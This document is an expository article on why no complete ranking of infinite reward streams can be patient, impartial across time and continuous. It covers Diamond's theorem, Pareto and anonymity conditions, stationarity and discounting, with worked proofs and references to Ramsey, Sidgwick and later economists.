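# The impossibility of patient and impartial preferences over infinite reward streams

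## Infinite reward streams and the demands on a ranking

An infinite reward stream is an endless sequence of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), one for each period of time. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use these streams to describe the consequences of a choice when they have no known end. To choose between two courses of action, a planner needs a rule for ranking the streams they produce. Most people would want the rule to rank a stream higher when some of its rewards go up. Many would also want it to be impartial, so that a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Ranking finite streams by the sum of their rewards meets both demands, but the demands conflict when streams are infinite. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that no complete ranking of infinite streams can meet both and also be continuous, in a sense defined below.

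### Generations and single agents

The numbers in a stream have two common readings. In the generational reading, xₜ is the utility of generation t, or how well life goes for the people alive then. In the single-agent reading, xₜ is the reward that one long-lived agent receives in period t. The mathematics is the same under either reading, and it applies to others too. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004), in *The Possibility of Ordering Infinite Utility Streams*, note that each number could also be the utility of one person in an infinite population.

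It is less clear whether the ethics is also the same. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928), the founding work on the subject, did not separate the two readings. Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, and in effect treated the nation as a single person living through all its dates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), it is doubtful that well-being adds up across generations the way it does within a life, though there is little evidence that the assumption leads to large errors. An older argument, from the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907), brings the readings closer together. He imagined an egoist who asks why he should give up his own pleasure for another person's, and replied that one may equally ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater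 one in his own future. If the self is only a series of feelings, as Hume held, then concern for a later part of the series needs a reason as much as concern for somebody else does.

### Why the horizon has no end

Not knowing when the world will end is reason enough to use infinite streams, even for someone who doesn't believe it will last for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a regress argument for this. Suppose a planner stops her calculation after T years. Because the world may continue, she has to say what resources should remain at T. To defend any particular amount, she must judge how well people could live on it afterwards, which brings the years after T back into the calculation. The same problem arises at any later cut-off.

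Ramsey encountered a version of this. He could derive a saving rule for a community that "goes on for ever" from the preferences and the technology alone, but for a man with T years to live, he first had to stipulate how much capital the man wanted to leave his heirs.

### The case for treating all times alike

Sidgwick made the moral case for impartiality in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He held that a person's happiness, seen impartially, is worth the same whenever that person lives. The date of a life does not itself make it go well or badly. He allowed, however, that the effects of our actions on posterity, and even the existence of posterity, are less certain than effects on people now. A planner may therefore discount a distant reward for the risk that it never arrives. This leaves open whether distance in time matters when the reward is sure to come.

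Ramsey assumed no discounting of later enjoyments against earlier ones. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. In the second half of his article, he worked out the consequences of a discount rate without endorsing it.

Ramsey had sounded quite different three years earlier, in a talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. He said that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that this was so far off that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, thinks it impossible to tell whether Ramsey had changed his mind by 1928 or merely wrote what seemed proper for a journal. He is entirely convinced by a third explanation, from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the article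 concerned the rate proper to public decisions. An after-dinner talk is thin evidence, but if Akao is right, Ramsey saw nothing wrong with a person discounting the future and objected only to a government doing so. Impartiality would then be a much stronger demand on the generational reading than on the single-agent one.

### Why the plain sum does not help

Adding up the rewards and preferring the larger total is an impartial rule, but it fails for some infinite streams. The streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) both total infinity, so the rule ranks them equally, although the second gives twice as much in every period. Other streams have no total, such as (1, −1, 1, −1, …), whose running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. For such reasons the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the undiscounted problem "not coherent", since nobody can maximise a quantity that does not exist.

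In an example attributed to the mathematician David Gale, a society must divide one cake, which neither grows nor spoils, among infinitely many generations. Because the cake is finite, the slices must shrink towards nothing under any plan. Utility scales have no natural zero, so the utility of eating nothing can be set to 1, which makes every plan's total plus infinity, or to −1, which makes every total minus infinity. Either way, the sum cannot be used to rank the plans. A cleverer formula would not identify a best plan either, because there isn't one. If each extra mouthful adds less utility than the one before, evening out any unequal division improves it, but the only perfectly equal division gives everyone nothing, which is the worst plan.

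Ramsey sought to avoid infinite totals without discounting. He supposed that the rate of enjoyment has a ceiling, which he called Bliss, and asked the planner to minimise the total shortfall from it. Suppose one plan falls short of Bliss by 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on, and another by 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The shortfalls total 8 and 4, so the second plan is better. This method works when streams approach Bliss quickly enough for the total shortfall to be finite. Shortfalls of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total is infinite. And if Bliss is 3, the streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) fall short by 2 and by 1 in every period, so both total shortfalls are infinite and the streams tie again.

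### What a ranking should do

Since no formula is obviously right, economists list the properties a good ranking should have and then ask whether any ranking has them all.

A ranking of reward streams must at least be a preorder, which is an "at least as good as" relation that is reflexive (every stream is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). One example ranks x as at least as good as y exactly when x is no lower in any period. This preorder places (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …) but leaves (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …) unranked relative to each other.

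Completeness also requires the relation to rank every pair of streams, with ties allowed. The period-by-period preorder is not complete, because it leaves the earlier pair unranked. Ranking streams by their first reward alone is complete, but it puts (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 9, 9, …).

A ranking function gives each stream one real number, higher for better streams. For example, the function "take the first reward" gives (1, 0, 0, …) the number 1 and (0, 9, 9, …) the number 0. Any ranking function yields a complete preorder, because any two real numbers can be compared, but some complete preorders don't come from any ranking function. Economists call a preorder a social welfare relation, a complete preorder a social welfare order, and a ranking function a social welfare function, as in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020).

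The next demands, named after Vilfredo Pareto, concern improvements to a stream. They differ in how widespread an improvement must be before the improved stream has to rank higher. Each example compares a stream with (0, 0, 0, …).

- Strong Pareto: a stream that is nowhere worse and somewhere better is strictly preferred. So (1, 0, 0, …) must beat (0, 0, 0, …), although only one period gains.
- Weak Pareto: a stream that is better in every period is strictly preferred. So (1, ½, ⅓, …) must beat (0, 0, 0, …), but the condition is silent about (1, 0, 0, …).
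- Uniform Pareto: a stream that is better in every period by at least some fixed positive amount is strictly preferred. So (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, …) must beat (0, 0, 0, …), but the condition is silent about (1, ½, ⅓, …), whose advantage dwindles to nothing.

Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, which implies uniform Pareto. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, study a condition between strong and weak Pareto. It ranks one stream above another if it is no worse in any period and better in all but finitely many. For example, it ranks (0, 1, ½, ⅓, …) above (0, 0, 0, …), where weak Pareto does not apply because the first period is no better.

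Impartiality across time takes two forms. Finite anonymity requires a ranking to treat two streams as equally good if one can be turned into the other by rearranging the rewards of finitely many periods. For example, (5, 0, 1, 1, 1, …) ties with (0, 5, 1, 1, 1, …), which swaps the first two rewards. Full anonymity extends this to all rearrangements, including those that move infinitely many rewards. It also ties (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …), because both contain infinitely many ones and zeros and so can be rearranged into each other. Finite anonymity is the standard formal meaning of impartiality, and from here on "anonymity" means finite anonymity unless preceded by "full".

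Impartiality on its own is easy to satisfy. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* points out that a function that gives every stream the same number is anonymous, but such a function is useless for ranking. Combined with strong Pareto and transitivity, anonymity helps rank streams that strong Pareto alone cannot. For example, neither (0, 3, 1, 1, …) nor (2, 0, 1, 1, …) is at least as high as the other in every period. Anonymity ranks (2, 0, 1, 1, …) equal to (0, 2, 1, 1, …), and strong Pareto ranks (0, 3, 1, 1, …) above (0, 2, 1, 1, …), so by transitivity (0, 3, 1, 1, …) ranks above (2, 0, 1, 1, …).

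Stationarity requires that adding the same first-period reward to the front of two streams not change how they are ranked. For example, if (2, 2, 2, …) beats (1, 1, 1, …), then (7, 2, 2, 2, …) must beat (7, 1, 1, 1, …). Dubey and Laguzzi find stationarity attractive because it guarantees time consistency, meaning that a planner who lives through the shared first period has no reason to revise her plan afterwards. Ramsey had the same worry in 1928 when he insisted on a constant discount rate. If people in 1928 applied a higher rate to the first fifty years than to later ones, they would weigh the year 2000 against 2050 differently from the people alive in 2000.

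### When two streams are close

The remaining demand is continuity, which requires that a ranking not reverse in the limit of ever smaller changes. For infinite streams, this depends on how "small" is defined, and two definitions are common.

A sequence of streams approaches a limit in the period-by-period sense if the reward in each period, taken separately, approaches the limit's reward in that period. It approaches the limit in the largest-gap sense, which mathematicians call the sup norm, if the biggest difference in any single period shrinks to zero. The constant streams (1, 1, 1, …), (½, ½, ½, …), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, …), … approach (0, 0, 0, …) in both senses. Repeatedly postponing a single reward of 1 gives the streams (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …), …. These approach (0, 0, 0, …) period by period, because the reward in any given period eventually becomes 0 and stays there, but the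 largest gap is always 1. The period-by-period sense therefore treats a long-delayed reward as nearly no reward, which is already a kind of impatience. The largest-gap sense does not, so it is the fairer one to use when studying patience.

Suppose a sequence of streams converges to a limit, in the sense that the largest gap between corresponding rewards shrinks to zero. Sup-norm continuity requires that if every stream in the sequence is at least as good as a stream y, the limit is too, and that if y is at least as good as every stream in the sequence, it is at least as good as the limit. A dictionary-style ranking, which compares the first rewards and looks at the second only to break a tie, violates this. It ranks (0.1, 0, 0, …), (0.01, 0, 0, …) and so on above (0, 1, 0, …), but ranks their limit (0, 0, 0, …) below it.

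Opinions differ on how much weight continuity deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there is no convincing argument against it, despite the example of dictionary-style rankings. Bossert and colleagues regard continuity and the existence of a ranking function as technical requirements with no ethical content, and are willing to drop both.

### The discounted sum

Exponential discounting meets every demand on the list except anonymity. It scores each stream by x₁ + βx₂ + β²x₃ + …, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1, so each period of delay multiplies a reward's weight by β. In Ramsey's illustration, utility today counts twice as much as utility a century later and four times as much as utility two centuries later, which gives a yearly β of about 0.993.

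Discounting makes the total finite if rewards stay within fixed limits. If no reward is larger than M in size, the score cannot exceed M/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, (1, 1, 1, …) scores 10 and (2, 2, 2, …) scores 20, so the two streams no longer tie as they did under the plain sum. The HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* states that discounting makes the total finite for all possible paths, but this is false if rewards grow fast enough. With β = 0.9 and rewards that double every period, the weighted rewards grow by a factor of 1.8 each period and their sum is infinite.

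The discounted sum meets the other demands. It gives every stream a score, so it is a ranking function and the ranking is complete. Every period has a positive weight, so any improvement raises the score. This gives strong Pareto, which implies the weak and uniform versions. If two streams never differ by more than ε in any period, their scores differ by at most ε/(1 − β), which gives sup-norm continuity. The score is also continuous in the period-by-period sense, because the total weight on all periods after a distant enough date is close to zero. Putting a reward c in front of a stream with score V produces the score c + βV. This preserves the order of streams, which gives stationarity.

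Anonymity fails at the first test. With β = 0.9, (1, 0, 0, …) scores 1 and (0, 1, 0, …) scores 0.9.

### Agents and policies

On the single-agent reading, streams usually come from a decision problem. An agent is anything that chooses an action in each period and receives a reward, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A Markov decision problem specifies a set of states, the actions available in each state, the reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one fixed action for each state. Given a starting state, each policy produces a stream of rewards, or of expected rewards if chance is involved. Suppose a factory can earn 1 in every period, or shut for one period to refit and earn 2 in every period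 after that. Leaving it alone yields (1, 1, 1, …) and refitting at once yields (0, 2, 2, …). A discounting owner refits only if β is above ½, while an owner who does not discount needs some other way to rank the two streams.

### What each proposal gives up

Economists and mathematicians have proposed many other ways to rank infinite reward streams. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) surveys overtaking, asymptotic and averaging criteria, as well as criteria based on an enlarged number system or on the worst-off. For streams with bounded rewards, the table compares the main proposals against the demands, where "continuity" means sup-norm continuity.

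| Proposal | How it compares two streams | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | By total reward, with less weight on later periods | Anonymity |
| Overtaking criterion | By whether the running total of their differences has a lower limit of zero or more | Completeness, continuity |
| Average overtaking | By the same test, applied to the running average of those totals | Completeness, continuity |
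| Long-run average | By the limit of the mean reward over the first T periods | Strong and weak Pareto; completeness where the limit does not exist |
| Agreement of all discount factors close enough to 1 (the idea behind Blackwell optimality) | By discounted sums, as β nears 1 | Completeness, continuity and, by a vanishing margin, anonymity |
| Lowest reward | By the greatest lower bound of the rewards | Strong and weak Pareto, stationarity |
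| Complete extension of a partial ranking | By a ranking that set theory proves to exist | Continuity, a ranking function, an explicit rule |

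## How much reordering and delay a patient ranking can ignore

Finite anonymity is only one way to make patience precise. Someone who claims not to care about timing might also accept endless reorderings of a stream, or a delay to the whole of it. These are separate demands:

- Finite anonymity allows only finitely many periods to trade rewards.
- Fixed-step anonymity also allows endless rearrangements, provided that each reward stays within its own block of periods and all blocks have the same length. With blocks of two, swapping the rewards in every block turns (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into (0, 1, 0, 1, …), so these streams tie.
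- Full anonymity allows every rearrangement.
- Indifference to delay ties a stream with the same stream pushed back by one period, with a 0 in the gap. It ties (1, 1, 1, …) with (0, 1, 1, …).

Full anonymity implies fixed-step anonymity, which implies finite anonymity because any finite set of swaps fits inside a long enough first block. None of these conditions implies indifference to delay. For example, ranking streams by their lowest reward is fully anonymous, but it puts (1, 1, 1, …) above (0, 1, 1, …). Anonymity allows this because only the second stream contains a 0, so no rearrangement turns one into the other.

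### Why full anonymity is too strong

Raising the reward in period 2 of (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). Strong Pareto ranks the new stream higher because it is better in period 2 and the same everywhere else. But the new stream is also a rearrangement of the original, since both contain infinitely many ones and zeros. The rearrangement moves the 1 in period 3 to period 2 and every later 1 to the previous odd period. It also moves the 0 in period 2 to period 4 and every later 0 to the next even period. Full anonymity therefore ranks the two streams equally, which contradicts strong Pareto.

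Weakening strong Pareto to weak Pareto does not remove the conflict. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) gives an example from the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel. The odd periods hold 1, ⅓, ⅕ and so on, falling towards 0, and the even periods hold 1½, 1¾, 1⅚ and so on, rising towards 2. Every period gains if each odd-period reward moves to the next odd period, the reward in period 2 moves to period 1, and each later even-period reward moves to the previous even period. Period 1 then has 1½ instead of 1, period 2 has 1¾ instead of 1½, period 3 has 1 instead of ⅓, and so on. Uniform Pareto is compatible with full anonymity, because ranking streams by the greatest lower bound of their rewards is fully anonymous, and if every reward rises by at least 0.1, so does that bound.

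Full anonymity also has a drawback that does not depend on any Pareto condition. Lauwers compares a stream that repeats ninety-nine ones and a zero with a stream that repeats a single one and ninety-nine zeros. Both contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so full anonymity ranks them as equally good, although 99 per cent of generations do well in the first and only 1 per cent in the second.

### Why delay matters even without impatience

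Indifference to delay contradicts strong Pareto. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) is better than its delayed version (0, 1, 1, …) in period 1 and equal to it afterwards, so strong Pareto ranks it higher. If the gap is filled with some reward c other than 0, a constant stream at any level other than c leads to the same contradiction. Weak Pareto also conflicts with indifference to delay when rewards keep rising. For example, (½, ¾, ⅞, …) is better in every period than its delayed version (0, ½, ¾, …). Uniform Pareto is compatible with indifference to delay for bounded rewards, and the long-run average, where it exists, satisfies both.

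A ranking can place a delayed stream below the original without giving any weight to dates. Swapping two rewards takes something from one period and gives it to another. Delaying (1, 1, 1, …) takes a reward of 1 from period 1, and no later period gains, because each already had a 1.

### Which rearrangements are compatible with strong Pareto

There are many versions of anonymity between the finite and the full one. Mitra and Basu (2007), in *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Quasi-Orderings for Infinite Utility Streams*, determined which of them a ranking can combine with strong Pareto. Call a rearrangement permissible for a preorder if every stream ties with its rearranged version. As Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010), in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity*, state the result, the permissible rearrangements of any preorder that satisfies strong Pareto meet two conditions:

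- Each one is cyclic. If someone repeats the rearrangement over and over, the reward that began in any given period returns there after finitely many repetitions. The number of repetitions can differ from period to period.
- Together they form a group. Performing one permissible rearrangement after another gives a permissible rearrangement, and so does undoing one.

Each permissible rearrangement must be cyclic. Suppose that repeating some rearrangement never returns a reward to its starting period. The reward's path then belongs to an endless chain of periods, … → a → b → c → d → …, and the rearrangement moves every reward on the chain one step along. Put a 1 in period b and in every period before it on the chain, and a 0 in all other periods. The rearrangement changes period c from 0 to 1 and leaves every other period unchanged. Strong Pareto ranks the new stream higher, so the rearrangement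 is not permissible. In the earlier example with (1, 0, 1, 0, …), the chain was … → 7 → 5 → 3 → 2 → 4 → 6 → ….

The group condition follows from the definition of a preorder. If a stream ties with its rearranged version, and that version ties with a further rearrangement, then by transitivity the original ties with the further rearrangement.

The converse also holds. Any group of cyclic rearrangements defines a preorder in which x ranks at least as high as y whenever some rearrangement in the group turns x into a stream that is nowhere lower than y. This preorder satisfies strong Pareto, and its permissible rearrangements are exactly those in the group. If the group contains all the finite rearrangements and no others, the preorder is the grading principle of the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Bossert and colleagues proved that a complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity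 exactly when it extends this principle, keeping all its ties and strict preferences and ranking the remaining pairs.

An example from Demichelis and colleagues shows that being cyclic is not enough without the group condition. One rearrangement swaps periods 1 and 2, periods 3 and 4, and so on. Another leaves period 1 alone and swaps periods 2 and 3, periods 4 and 5, and so on. Doing either twice puts every reward back, so both are cyclic. But applying one and then the other turns (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) into (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and then into (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is the original stream with its first reward reduced to 0. A ranking that satisfies strong Pareto can therefore ignore either set of swaps, but not both, so no ranking is the most impartial one compatible with strong Pareto.

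Relaxing transitivity helps only partly. *Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams* (Adachi, Cato and Kamaga, 2014) examines three coherence requirements weaker than transitivity. Under each, permissible rearrangements must still be cyclic, but a weaker condition replaces the requirement that they form a group.

Fixed-step rearrangements meet both of Mitra and Basu's conditions. Each reward stays within its block, so it returns to its starting period after finitely many repetitions. The rearrangements also form a group, because blocks of two and blocks of three, for example, both fit into blocks of six. Fixed-step anonymity is therefore compatible with strong Pareto, and the two together rank streams that finite anonymity and strong Pareto leave unranked. In Lauwers's example, they rank (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, …) above (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, …). Swapping within blocks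 of two turns the second stream into (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, …), which is worse than the first in period 1 and equal to it afterwards.

Strong Pareto also permits rearrangements that are not fixed-step. Demichelis and colleagues construct larger groups whose blocks grow over time, for instance with blocks ending at periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Some permissible rearrangements move every generation, and some exchange generations that are arbitrarily far apart.

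### The clash with stationarity

A ranking that satisfies fixed-step anonymity and strong Pareto treats some very similar swaps differently. It ignores endless swaps of periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, but it cannot also ignore endless swaps of periods 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Stationarity does not allow this difference, because it requires that adding the same first reward to two streams leave their ranking unchanged. Let x = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, …), and write (0, x) for the stream x with a 0 added in front.

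1. Swapping the rewards in each block of two turns x into y, so x ties with y.
2. By stationarity, (0, x) ties with (0, y).
3. The stream (0, x) is (0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is y. So y ties with (0, y), and by transitivity x ties with (0, y).
4. The stream (0, y) is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). It is worse than x in period 1 and equal to x in every later period, so strong Pareto ranks x above (0, y). This contradicts step 3.

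The proof requires neither completeness nor continuity, so leaving some streams unranked does not avoid the contradiction. It uses only the half of stationarity that lets a planner add the same first reward to two streams without changing their ranking. Lauwers derives the same contradiction from the other half, which lets the planner remove a shared first reward.

Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, credit Bhaskar Dutta with showing that any ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and stationarity and can compare x with y must put x higher. Suppose instead that y were at least as good as x. By stationarity, (0, y) would be at least as good as (0, x), which is y. Then (0, y) would also be at least as good as x, but strong Pareto makes x better than (0, y). The overtaking criterion, which is stationary, ranks x above y.

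Asheim and colleagues describe this preference as a weak form of impatience, but that depends on how one interprets the relationship between the two streams. The stream y is a rearrangement of x, which suggests that a patient planner should be indifferent between them. But y is also x delayed by one period, and strong Pareto already counts some delays as losses.

Stationarity allows slightly more than finite anonymity. Demichelis and colleagues prove that strong Pareto and stationarity are compatible with ignoring certain rearrangements that move infinitely many periods, if the moves become sparse enough. One example swaps each square-numbered period with the next (1 with 2, 4 with 5, 9 with 10, and so on). Every rearrangement in the group they construct leaves infinitely many periods in place. They find it tempting to conjecture that the same is true of every rearrangement that a stationary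 ranking with strong Pareto can ignore, but they prove it only for groups built from blocks.

### Ranking functions and time consistency

For rankings that come from a ranking function, stationarity can conflict even with finite anonymity. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a ranking satisfies strong Pareto and stationarity, and that every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream. (For complete rankings that satisfy strong Pareto, sup-norm continuity guarantees this last condition.) Then (0, 1, 1, …) ties with some (c, c, c, …), where c is less than 1 because (0, 1, 1, …) is worse than (1, 1, 1, …). By stationarity, the tie remains when we add a 1 in front of both streams, so (1, 0, 1, 1, …) ties with (1, c, c, …). By strong Pareto, (1, c, c, …) is better than (c, c, c, …), which ties with (0, 1, 1, …). So (1, 0, 1, 1, …) ranks above (0, 1, 1, 1, …), which violates finite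 anonymity because the two streams differ only by a swap of the first two rewards.

Basu and Mitra showed in 2003 that no ranking function, stationary or not, satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. To isolate the effect of stationarity, Asheim and colleagues replace strong Pareto with two much weaker assumptions: the function must never fall when rewards rise, and lowering the first reward of a constant stream must lower its score. They also replace continuity with the requirement that the scores of constant streams have no sudden jumps over some range of reward levels. Under these assumptions, no ranking function is both stationary and finitely anonymous. The other conditions are compatible without stationarity, since ranking streams by their lowest reward meets them all.

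This conflict disappears if the ranking need not come from a ranking function. One such ranking places x at least as high as y if, for some T, x's total over the first T periods is at least y's and x is at least as high as y in every later period. This ranking satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and stationarity, but leaves many pairs unranked.

A planner could also keep fixed-step anonymity and strong Pareto and give up stationarity. If she then uses the same ranking afresh in each period, her preferences are not time consistent. Today she strictly prefers (0, x) to (0, y), because (0, x) equals y, y ties with x, and x beats (0, y). Once the shared 0 has passed, she is indifferent between the remaining streams, x and y.

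The planner could restore consistency by changing the ranking as time passes, but this has drawbacks. Asheim and colleagues give the example of ranking by the lowest reward. If the planner keeps counting past rewards, after one very bad period she must treat all futures that never fall below it as equally good. They do not think giving up stationarity is irrational. A planner who knows her preferences will change can choose the best plan she will actually follow. They concede that this turns planning into a game between the planner's present and future selves, or between generations, and that such games can have several equilibria, some of them bad.

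### Why the main theorems assume only finite anonymity

We would learn little about completeness or continuity from an impossibility theorem that assumed full anonymity, because full anonymity contradicts strong Pareto even without them. Assuming an intermediate version would require choosing among groups of rearrangements, many of which conflict with stationarity. Finite anonymity requires only that swapping any two periods make no difference, since transitivity extends this to all finite rearrangements. It is compatible with strong Pareto and stationarity, so if a theorem shows that it conflicts with strong Pareto and some further condition taken together, the further condition contributes to the conflict. Any such theorem also applies to fixed-step and full anonymity, because both imply finite anonymity.

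## Diamond's theorem and the demand for continuity

The Suppes grading principle satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that no complete preorder of streams with rewards between 0 and 1 can satisfy both and also be continuous in the sup norm, which measures the distance between two streams by their largest gap in any period. Lauwers notes that Diamond credited the result to another economist, Menahem Yaari. Diamond's article also covers continuity based on period-by-period closeness, for which the conflict is much easier to prove.

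### Postponing a single reward

Finite anonymity ranks (1, 0, 0, …) equally with (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …), and every other stream that contains a single 1 and is otherwise 0. As the 1 moves later, these streams approach (0, 0, 0, …) period by period. If preferences were continuous under this kind of convergence, (0, 0, 0, …) would be at least as good as (1, 0, 0, …), but strong Pareto ranks (1, 0, 0, …) higher.

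A patient planner can avoid this result by rejecting period-by-period closeness as already impatient. If closeness is measured by the largest gap in any period, the argument fails, because the streams never come closer than 1 to (0, 0, 0, …). They don't approach any other limit either, since the largest gap between any two of them is 1.

To prove the theorem for the largest-gap sense of closeness, we need a stream whose finite rearrangements come closer and closer to a better stream. This stream must contain many levels of reward, spaced more and more finely, because two different streams of zeros and ones are always 1 apart.

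### The proof for the largest-gap sense

Build a stream x from blocks that climb from 0 to 1. The first block is 0, 1, the next is 0, ½, 1, the next is 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1, and each later block halves the step again. Let y be the same stream with its first reward raised from 0 to 1:

x = (0, 1, 0, ½, 1, 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1, 0, ⅛, …)

y = (1, 1, 0, ½, 1, 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1, 0, ⅛, …)

Finite rearrangements of x can come as close to y as we like. Start with the block whose step is ½, in periods 3 to 5. Move its 1 from period 5 to period 1, its ½ from period 4 to period 5, and its 0 from period 3 to period 4. Then move the 0 from period 1 into the empty place in period 3. The result is

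R₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0, ½, 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1, 0, ⅛, …),

which is ½ lower than y in periods 4 and 5 and equal to it everywhere else.

Now go back to x and do the same with the block whose step is ¼, in periods 6 to 10. Its 1 goes to period 1, its other rewards each move one period later, and the 0 from period 1 goes to period 6. This gives

R₂ = (1, 1, 0, ½, 1, 0, 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 0, ⅛, …),

which is ¼ lower than y in periods 7 to 10 and equal to it everywhere else. In general, the block with step 1/2ᵏ gives a rearrangement Rₖ that is 1/2ᵏ lower than y in 2ᵏ periods and equal to it in all the others. The theorem follows in three steps:

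1. Strong Pareto ranks y above x, because y is better in period 1 and equal afterwards.
2. Finite anonymity ties x with every Rₖ, because each Rₖ rearranges only 2ᵏ + 2 rewards. So x is at least as good as every Rₖ.
3. The largest gap between Rₖ and y is 1/2ᵏ, which shrinks to zero. By sup-norm continuity, x is at least as good as y, which contradicts step 1.

Each rearrangement moves a 1 from a later period to period 1, replaces it with the next lower reward, and continues in this way until the 0 from period 1 fills the last gap. The later periods together lose exactly what period 1 gains, since 2ᵏ losses of 1/2ᵏ add up to 1. The sup norm measures the size of the largest loss but not the number of losses, so the losses disappear in the limit while the gain in period 1 remains.

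### What the proof uses

The proof doesn't use completeness, so even an incomplete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity must violate continuity. This is why the overtaking criterion is discontinuous as well as incomplete.

The proof also uses only half of continuity, namely that if a stream is at least as good as every stream in a sequence, it is at least as good as the limit. The other half, that if every stream in a sequence is at least as good as a given stream, so is the limit, is also enough on its own. Subtracting every reward in x from 1 gives (1, 0, 1, ½, 0, …), and the matching rearrangements approach the same stream with its first reward lowered to 0. Each rearrangement is as good as (1, 0, 1, ½, 0, …), so the lowered stream would be at least as good too.

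Another common definition of continuity requires a strict preference to survive all small enough changes to either stream. Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2007) note in *Continuity and Egalitarianism in the Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* that the two definitions agree for complete rankings. They can differ for incomplete ones, but the theorem holds under both. Under the second definition, if y beats x, then any Rₖ close enough to y must also beat x, which contradicts finite anonymity because it ranks Rₖ and x as equal.

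Completeness makes it possible to score streams when a ranking is also continuous and satisfies strong Pareto. Take any stream with rewards between 0 and 1. The constant stream (1, 1, 1, …) is at least as good as it, and (0, 0, 0, …) is no better. By completeness, every constant stream falls into at least one of these two groups, and by continuity, each group includes its boundary. The groups therefore share a constant stream (c, c, c, …), which ties with the original, and strong Pareto ensures that there is only one. Using c as the stream's score gives a ranking function. So for complete rankings, Diamond's theorem also follows from Basu and Mitra's later result that no ranking function satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

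### Weakening strong Pareto

Strong Pareto is demanding for infinite streams because the ranking has to respond to an improvement in one period out of infinitely many. Weak Pareto requires a strict preference only when every period improves. According to Lauwers, Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* (2003) that no complete ranking satisfies even this weaker condition together with sup-norm continuity and finite anonymity.

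The chains of promotions above extend to this case. If we leave out the 1 at the end of each block, every reward is below 1 and the stream is (0, 0, ½, 0, ¼, ½, ¾, …). We then raise the reward in period 1 by half of its distance to 1, the reward in period 2 by a third, the reward in period 3 by a quarter, and so on. The new stream begins (½, ⅓, ⅝, …) and is better in every period, so it ranks higher under weak Pareto.

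To approach the improved stream by finite rearrangements, we choose a distant date N. For each period up to N, we find a separate block after N with very small steps, and use a chain of promotions in that block to lift the period close to its improved level. We leave the remaining periods alone, because their improvements are smaller than 1/N. As N grows and the steps become finer, the largest gap between the rearranged stream and the improved one shrinks to zero. Every rearrangement ties with the original stream, so by continuity the original is at least as good as the improved one. This contradicts weak Pareto.

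This method can't be extended to uniform Pareto. A finite rearrangement leaves every reward after some date in place, so if the improved stream is better by at least 0.1 in every period, no such rearrangement can bring the largest gap between the two streams below 0.1. No other method can prove the impossibility for uniform Pareto either, because ranking streams by the greatest lower bound of their rewards is complete, sup-norm continuous and finitely anonymous, and satisfies uniform Pareto. The impossibility therefore covers improvements that shrink toward zero, but not improvements of at least some fixed size in every period.

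### Replacing anonymity with a preference for equality

Anonymity requires indifference between rearrangements of the same rewards, but it does not favour equal streams over unequal ones. *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation of Infinite Utility* (Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues, 2006) replaced anonymity with the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. This principle makes a stream strictly better when some reward moves from a better-off period to a worse-off one, as long as the receiving period does not end up better off than the giving one.

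This is another kind of impartiality across time, since it applies whichever of the two periods comes first. The discounted sum violates it. With β = 0.9, moving a reward of 1 from period 1 to period 2 turns (3, 0, 0, …) into (2, 1, 0, …) and lowers the score from 3 to 2.9.

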